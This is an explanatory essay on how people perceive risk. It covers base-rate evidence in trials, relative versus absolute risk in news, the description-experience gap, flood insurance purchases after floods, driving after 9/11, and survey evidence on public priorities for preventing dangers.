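Jurors in a real trial have no detective's estimate to start from, and the law may forbid them to use a base rate. Thompson and Schumann point out that American courts almost always exclude what lawyers call "naked statistical evidence", such as the fact that one company runs 90% of the buses on the route where a bus hit someone. The share of Blue cabs in the cab problem is the same kind of evidence, so a juror who ignored it would be reasoning much as the courts require, even though doing so breaks Bayes' rule.

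Most later mock-jury studies found that people give forensic evidence too little weight. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, argue that some earlier researchers had used the wrong standard. If a juror thinks the laboratory wrongly reports a match 1 time in 100, a DNA match should multiply the odds of guilt by only about 100, even if an expert says that just one person in a million would match by coincidence. Researchers who used only the expert's figure would conclude that this juror gave the match far too little weight.

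Thompson and Newman asked 541 people how likely they thought a coincidence, a laboratory error or a frame-up was. Given those estimates, people gave DNA evidence about the right weight but shoeprint evidence too little. Many still interpreted the expert's testimony fallaciously, and those who did weighed the evidence differently and reached different verdicts.

These were all individual judgements about invented cases. Discussion with other jurors might correct a person's fallacy, but Thompson and Schumann's results suggest that it could also persuade them to accept one.

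### A halved risk on the BBC website

News stories often report that something doubles or halves a risk without stating the original risk. In *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) tested how readers interpret such reports. They used a real BBC story from March 2019 about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline in memory and thinking. One version said that eating mushrooms more than twice a week lowered the chance of a diagnosis by 50%. The other said that about 9 in 100 people who ate that many were diagnosed, compared with 19 in 100 who ate them less than once a week.

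The analysis included 1,093 readers who took a survey linked at the end of the story. Of these, 189 had read only about the 50% reduction and had to estimate the two absolute risks. Their median estimates were 17 and 9 in 100, very close to the true figures.

Hardly any individual reader was that accurate. The median error was 11 points for the higher risk and 6 points for the lower one, and 97% of the estimates were wrong. The median estimates were right because overestimates and underestimates roughly balanced out. Readers asked to recall the absolute figures from the other version had a median error of zero, but they only had to remember two numbers.

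When asked for a base rate, readers could supply one, and many then halved it correctly, so they evidently don't treat "50% lower" as a complete description of a risk. The base rate they choose determines how much the news seems to matter. A reader who believes that 40 people in 100 would otherwise be diagnosed will think mushrooms prevent 20 diagnoses, while one who believes the figure is 4 in 100 will think they prevent 2. About one reader in six reported that the risk went up, perhaps because they had mixed up the two answer boxes.

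The medians may not be as accurate for other stories. These readers had an average age of 52, four-fifths had a degree, and all had finished an article about memory decline, so they may have known better than most people how common it is. Farmer and colleagues doubt that a crowd would do as well with a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Errors also won't cancel out if most people share the same misconception.

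The survey measured what readers believed the base rate was, not whether they would have thought of it unprompted. Farmer and colleagues describe an earlier study of patients that comes closer to measuring that. In that study, 57% would choose a medicine when they read about its benefit in relative terms, compared with 15% when they read about the same benefit in absolute terms. Those patients may have ignored the base rate or assumed one that was much too high.

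## Do salient disasters change how people insure and travel?

Many people who live near rivers don't insure against floods, though they should be keen to if salience makes people exaggerate dramatic and frightening dangers. Diffenbaugh and Burke (2024), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households*, cite estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties have no flood insurance. Cai and Song (2016), in *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take up Decisions*, mention a new rainfall insurance policy in rural India with a take-up rate of only 5–10%. Yet many Americans stopped flying after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues (2026), in *High impact low probability events*, repeat the finding that people often either overestimate how frequent rare disasters are or dismiss them entirely, which would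 cover both cases.

Which of these errors people make may depend partly on whether they learn about a danger from a description, such as a news report, or from their own experience.

### Reading about a risk and living with it

When people read that an outcome has a small probability, they tend to choose as if it were more likely than it is. Economists and psychologists have used this to explain why people buy lottery tickets and insurance. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, found that people who had to discover the probabilities for themselves tended to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were. They gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two options. Half the students read what each option could pay and how often. The others pressed two on-screen buttons as many times as they liked to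 see sample outcomes, then chose one to play for real money.

In one choice, which resembles insurance, students could accept a certain loss of 3 points, like a premium, or take a 10% chance of losing 32 points, like going without cover. Going without is slightly worse on average (0.10 × 32 = 3.2 points). Among students who read the probabilities, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who pressed the buttons. Across all six choices, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Psychologists call this difference the *description-experience gap*.

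Students typically pressed each button only about seven times. Someone who presses the risky button seven times has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the loss. In the insurance-like choice, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than its probability implied chose to gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. The second half of each student's sample predicted the final choice better than the first half (75% against 59%), so recent outcomes seem to have counted for more.

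Later experiments found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 points. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, as an insurance premium is, and close to zero when both were risky. In 36% of cases people stopped sampling before they had seen every possible outcome, so they were missing information rather than misjudging what they saw. But small samples don't explain the whole gap, because some of it remained even when the outcomes people saw closely matched the true probabilities. Evidence that people favour recent outcomes was mixed, with 10 of 21 studies finding that they did, 9 finding no difference and 2 finding the opposite.

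The gap may help explain some disagreements between doctors and patients. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. Parents can read that figure, but a doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen such a seizure.

In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (2021), Hertwig and Wulff apply the idea to larger dangers. After decades of threats from North Korea and 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, most South Koreans seem to take little notice of a new launch. An American visitor to Seoul saw hotel guests carry on with breakfast when news of one arrived. South Koreans reacted quickly to COVID-19, however, possibly because the authorities had handled an outbreak of a related disease badly in 2015.

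### Twenty years beside a river

Suppose a house has a 1 in 100 chance of flooding each year, the threshold that American officials use to define a "100-year flood plain". If one year's weather tells us nothing about the next, the chance that someone who lives there for 20 years sees no flood is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

So about 82% of such people have never seen their home flood. The other 18% have seen at least one flood in 20 years, which is at least five times the true rate. Someone who judged the risk only by those 20 years would put it either at zero or far too high.

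Neighbouring houses tend to flood together, so residents across a whole town are likely to think for decades that they are safe and then, after one flood, that they are in great danger. Across many houses that flooded independently, these errors would cancel out, and the average estimate would be correct.

A 1% yearly risk of flooding adds up to a 26% chance of at least one flood over 30 years. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* describes buying insurance as accepting a sure cost to avoid the chance of a much larger one, and notes that few people in flood-prone parts of the United States buy it voluntarily. "Broad bracketing" means considering many such choices together. A householder who instead considers each renewal separately can easily dismiss the 1% risk every year.

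### Flood insurance after a flood

The best evidence on what happens after a disaster comes from *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014), which compared American flood insurance records with the dates of large regional floods. Ordinary American home insurance excludes flood damage, so people decide each year whether to buy a separate policy from a federal programme. The government sets the prices nationally, and a new flood doesn't change them, even for households whose homes were flooded. In most places, a flood also doesn't change the government's flood plain maps, which give the official estimate of the risk.

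The number of policies per person was steady in the years before a flood. It was 8% higher in the year of the flood and 9% higher the year after, then gradually fell back. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer detect a difference. These increases are relative, so if a third of a town's households had flood insurance, a 9% rise would bring the share to only about 36%. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014), which covers 153 counties in Georgia from 1978 to 2010, also reports a short-lived rise after recent floods.

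After a flood, people bought more flood insurance even in communities that had stayed dry, provided they received the same local television news as the flooded ones. In the year of a flood, the number of policies rose by 7.9% in flooded communities and by 3.1% in dry ones in the same television market. Local stations in markets with a major flood broadcast more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. Dry communities responded more strongly when the flood had covered more of their market. Within a market, which can stretch for hundreds of miles, the response was no weaker far from the flooded area. Dry communities close to a flood but in a different market mostly showed little response, except in the county nearest to the flooded area.

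The later surveys of death rates found no link between media coverage and people's estimates, but here the news seems to have changed what people bought.

### Did salience cause the rise?

Buying insurance after a flood can be reasonable, because a flood is evidence about how often floods happen. Whether the response is biased depends on how large it is and how long it lasts. If two towns have each flooded in 5 of the past 50 years and only one floods this year, people who weigh every year equally would now put the yearly chance at 6/51, or 11.8%, in the flooded town and 5/51, or 9.8%, in the other. After nine more years without a flood in either town, their estimates would be 6/60, or 10.0%, and 5/60, or 8.3%. The difference between the towns would shrink only from 2.0 percentage points to 1.7.

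Now suppose that memories fade, so that each year counts 10% less than the year after it:

estimated yearly chance = total weight of the flood years / total weight of all years

The difference between the towns would start at about 10 points and fall to about 4 after nine dry years. Fading memories thus produce both a bigger jump and a faster decline. (Gallagher's version of this model also includes a belief that people hold before the records begin.)

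Gallagher used the record of floods since 1958 to simulate people who weighed all years equally and people who gave older floods less weight. The simulations with equal weights could not match both the size of the jump in insurance after a flood and the speed of its decline. The best-fitting versions all gave old floods less weight than recent ones. Writing for a general audience, Gallagher contrasts floods with an earlier study of cancer cases, in which people did seem to use all the evidence. The cancer cases occurred within three years, whereas past floods are spread over decades, although flood maps summarise them.

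Old floods could also lose their influence because people move. On average, about 5.5% of a county's residents had arrived within the past year, and newcomers may know only about the floods they have seen since moving. A model in which people count only those floods could also match the pattern, without anyone forgetting. The newcomers' ignorance might be reasonable, since looking up a town's history takes effort. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The rise in insurance faded faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, but it was no larger in counties with more newcomers.

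The availability heuristic would also explain the pattern, as Gallagher acknowledges, because recent floods come to mind more easily than old ones. The television results are the best evidence for this view. People in dry communities responded about as strongly to floods in places with a different flood history from their own as to floods in places with a similar one, whereas a careful learner would pay more attention to places with similar risks.

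However, news of a flood can lead people to buy flood insurance without making them think floods are more likely. It may remind them that their home insurance doesn't cover floods, or prompt them to do something they had been putting off. Private companies sell the federal policies and earn money on each one, so they also have a reason to advertise while a flood is in the news. Gallagher's records show purchases but not what people believed about flood risk, so they can't distinguish these explanations from salience bias.

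### Driving after September 2001

In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), Gigerenzer uses the term *dread risk* for an unlikely event that kills many people at once. He argues that people try so hard to avoid such events that they can expose themselves to a greater danger. After the attacks of 11 September, Americans flew less, and traffic on interstate highways rose for a year. Since driving is more dangerous than flying the same distance, some of those who switched would have died on the roads.

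Gigerenzer first estimated the extra road deaths after the September 11 attacks by comparing October to December 2001 with the average for the same months from 1996 to 2000. According to Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, 353 more people than usual died in car crashes in those three months, compared with 266 who died aboard the four hijacked planes. A later estimate for the full year after the attacks was 1,595 extra deaths.

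Even these large totals are a small share of all road deaths. Roughly 42,000 Americans died on the roads each year at the time, so 353 is about 3% of the deaths in a normal three months. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how many people would have died on the roads without the attacks. If road deaths had been growing by 1% a year, late 2001 would have been about 3% above the average for the previous five years anyway. Annual totals had been fairly flat, which makes the estimate more credible, but a mild autumn or a change in the economy could still account for part of the increase.

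Even if the attacks caused all the extra driving, fear may not have been the only reason for it. Airlines cut their schedules and airports added security checks, which made short flights less convenient. Traffic figures don't distinguish people who drove to avoid long queues from those who drove because they feared a hijacking. Road deaths might also have risen because frightened or distracted people drove badly, even if they drove no further than usual.

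Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer later looked at why traffic deaths rose more in some states than in others after 9/11. The Association for Psychological Science's *Fear and Driving Opportunity Motivated Changes in Driving Behavior After 9/11* reports that fear explained only part of the difference. People's opportunities to drive also mattered, since a nervous traveller without a car or a convenient motorway may stay at home.

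*Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (López-Rousseau, 2005) examined train travel, highway traffic and fatal accidents in Spain after terrorists bombed trains in Madrid on 11 March 2004. Spaniards took fewer trains in the following months, as Americans had taken fewer flights after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but unlike Americans they didn't drive more instead. López-Rousseau suggests that the difference has social and political causes. For example, Spaniards may have depended less on cars, or decades of attacks by the Basque group ETA may have made terrorism less of a shock to them. One comparison between two countries can't show which of these mattered, if either did.

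The comparison shows that road deaths are a poor measure of fear. People in two countries could be equally afraid of another attack, but road deaths would rise only where that fear led people to drive more.

### What a purchase or a journey leaves out

Insurance purchases are also an imperfect measure of how likely people think a disaster is, because they depend on the premium and on whether a household could afford the loss. A house with a 1% yearly chance of a flood that would cause $100,000 of damage has an expected loss of $1,000 a year. The federal programme adds 30–40% to expected damage to cover its expenses, so the premium would be about $1,300 to $1,400. A household that cared only about its average costs would buy cover only if it put the chance of a flood above about 1.3% or 1.4%, so it would decline if it knew the correct figure. A neighbour who thought the chance was only 0.5%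 might still buy cover because they couldn't afford to rebuild.

In this example, the uninsured household has the more accurate belief, but an observer who knew only which household had bought insurance would probably guess the opposite.

A family that buys insurance after a flood may now think another flood is more likely. Or it may have learned how much repairs cost, how unpleasant the cleaning is, or what its existing policy excludes. Gallagher was able to test the explanation about cost, and found that insurance take-up rose about as much after cheap floods as after expensive ones. This makes it less likely that people were learning about the cost of damage, but it doesn't show that they were revising their estimate of the chance of a flood.

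The same is true of travel. Suppose a long drive carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Someone who drives instead of flying purely to be safer must think the flight is riskier than the drive. But a person can know the flight is safer and still drive because they cannot bear the thought of a hijacking. The laboratory volunteers who offered more for terrorism cover than for cover against any cause of death could have been paying to ease the same kind of fear.

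The button experiments don't measure beliefs directly either. Hertwig and colleagues worked out from students' choices how much influence the rare outcomes had. The students never had to say how likely they thought those outcomes were. Hertwig and Wulff say only that people choose *as if* they gave rare events too little weight.

To find out whether a disaster distorts judged probability, researchers would have to ask the same households, before and after it, how likely they think a flood is in the coming year, how much damage they expect, how worried they are, and whether they know what a policy covers and costs. They could then compare the probability estimates with the local flood record, which matters because many people may start with an estimate that is too low, and a higher one after a flood could be more accurate. If estimates and insurance purchases rose above what the record justified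 and later fell together, salience or fading memory would be a good explanation. If purchases rose while estimates stayed the same, researchers would have to look for an explanation in worry, money or knowledge of the policy.

People who have lived through a flood also differ from those who haven't in where they live and often in what they earn. Cai and Song avoid this problem with insurance games in which some people experience more simulated disasters than others, regardless of their circumstances, though a simulated disaster is surely less upsetting than a real one.

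### What people want the government to prevent

The United States spends over $100 billion a year on fighting terrorism, which kills very few Americans. Many writers have blamed such priorities on voters who misjudge the danger. Friedman (2019), in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, tested this by measuring beliefs and priorities separately. In the survey, 3,000 Americans compared pairs of dangers from a list of 100, ranging from cancer to asteroids. For each pair, they were asked which danger had killed more Americans in the past year, which was more unfair to its victims, which the federal government had more responsibility for reducing, or which deserved more federal money. A danger's score on each question was the share of its comparisons in which respondents chose it.

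Respondents chose the deadlier danger 72% of the time, about as often as the Oregon students in the 1970s. Across the whole list, their scores for deaths had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of the actual numbers. They didn't do equally well with every danger, though. These rankings come from Friedman's supplementary tables, where 1 is the highest of the 100:

| Danger | Actual deaths | Perceived deaths | Unfairness | Government's responsibility | Spending priority |
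|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 73 | 51 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Floods | 70 | 47 | 31 | 45 | 47 |
| Tornadoes | 72 | 53 | 41 | 97 | 84 |

Respondents ranked terrorism, floods and tornadoes about 20 places too high for deaths. Salience could explain this, but so could random errors, which push rare causes up a list. Overestimating deaths can't be the main reason terrorism was such a high priority, because respondents thought floods and tornadoes killed about as many Americans but gave them much lower priority. Terrorism differed in that respondents thought it was exceptionally unfair and that the government had a special duty to prevent it.

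The same was true of the list as a whole. Friedman used people's views of each danger to predict its priority score, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. When the other ratings stayed the same, a rise of 1 in the unfairness score went with a rise of 0.41 in priority. The figure was 0.34 for the government's responsibility and only 0.11 for how much harm people thought the danger did. These results held for both Republicans and Democrats. Respondents did give some weight to harm, since they gave the highest priority to cancer and heart disease, and perceived harm by itself accounted for about a third of the variation in priorities.

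Comparing pairs shows only how people rank dangers. Someone could correctly rank terrorism below diabetes and still think terrorism kills 10,000 Americans a year. Friedman replies that even this belief would not justify terrorism's priority, because people pay little political attention to many dangers that do kill that many, such as falls. A more difficult objection is that people may first feel strongly about terrorism and then call it unfair to justify the feeling. The survey was correlational, so it can't rule this out.

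An earlier survey, reported in *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, suggests a different conclusion. It asked 122 members of a professional society for risk analysis and 150 people without that expertise about a range of risks. How much people wanted done about a risk depended largely on how worried they were, and their worry depended largely on how probable they thought the harm was. Misjudged probabilities could therefore still affect priorities by changing how much people worry. But the survey asked about personal as well as government action, and people may pay more attention to probability when deciding how to protect themselves than when deciding what the government owes to others.
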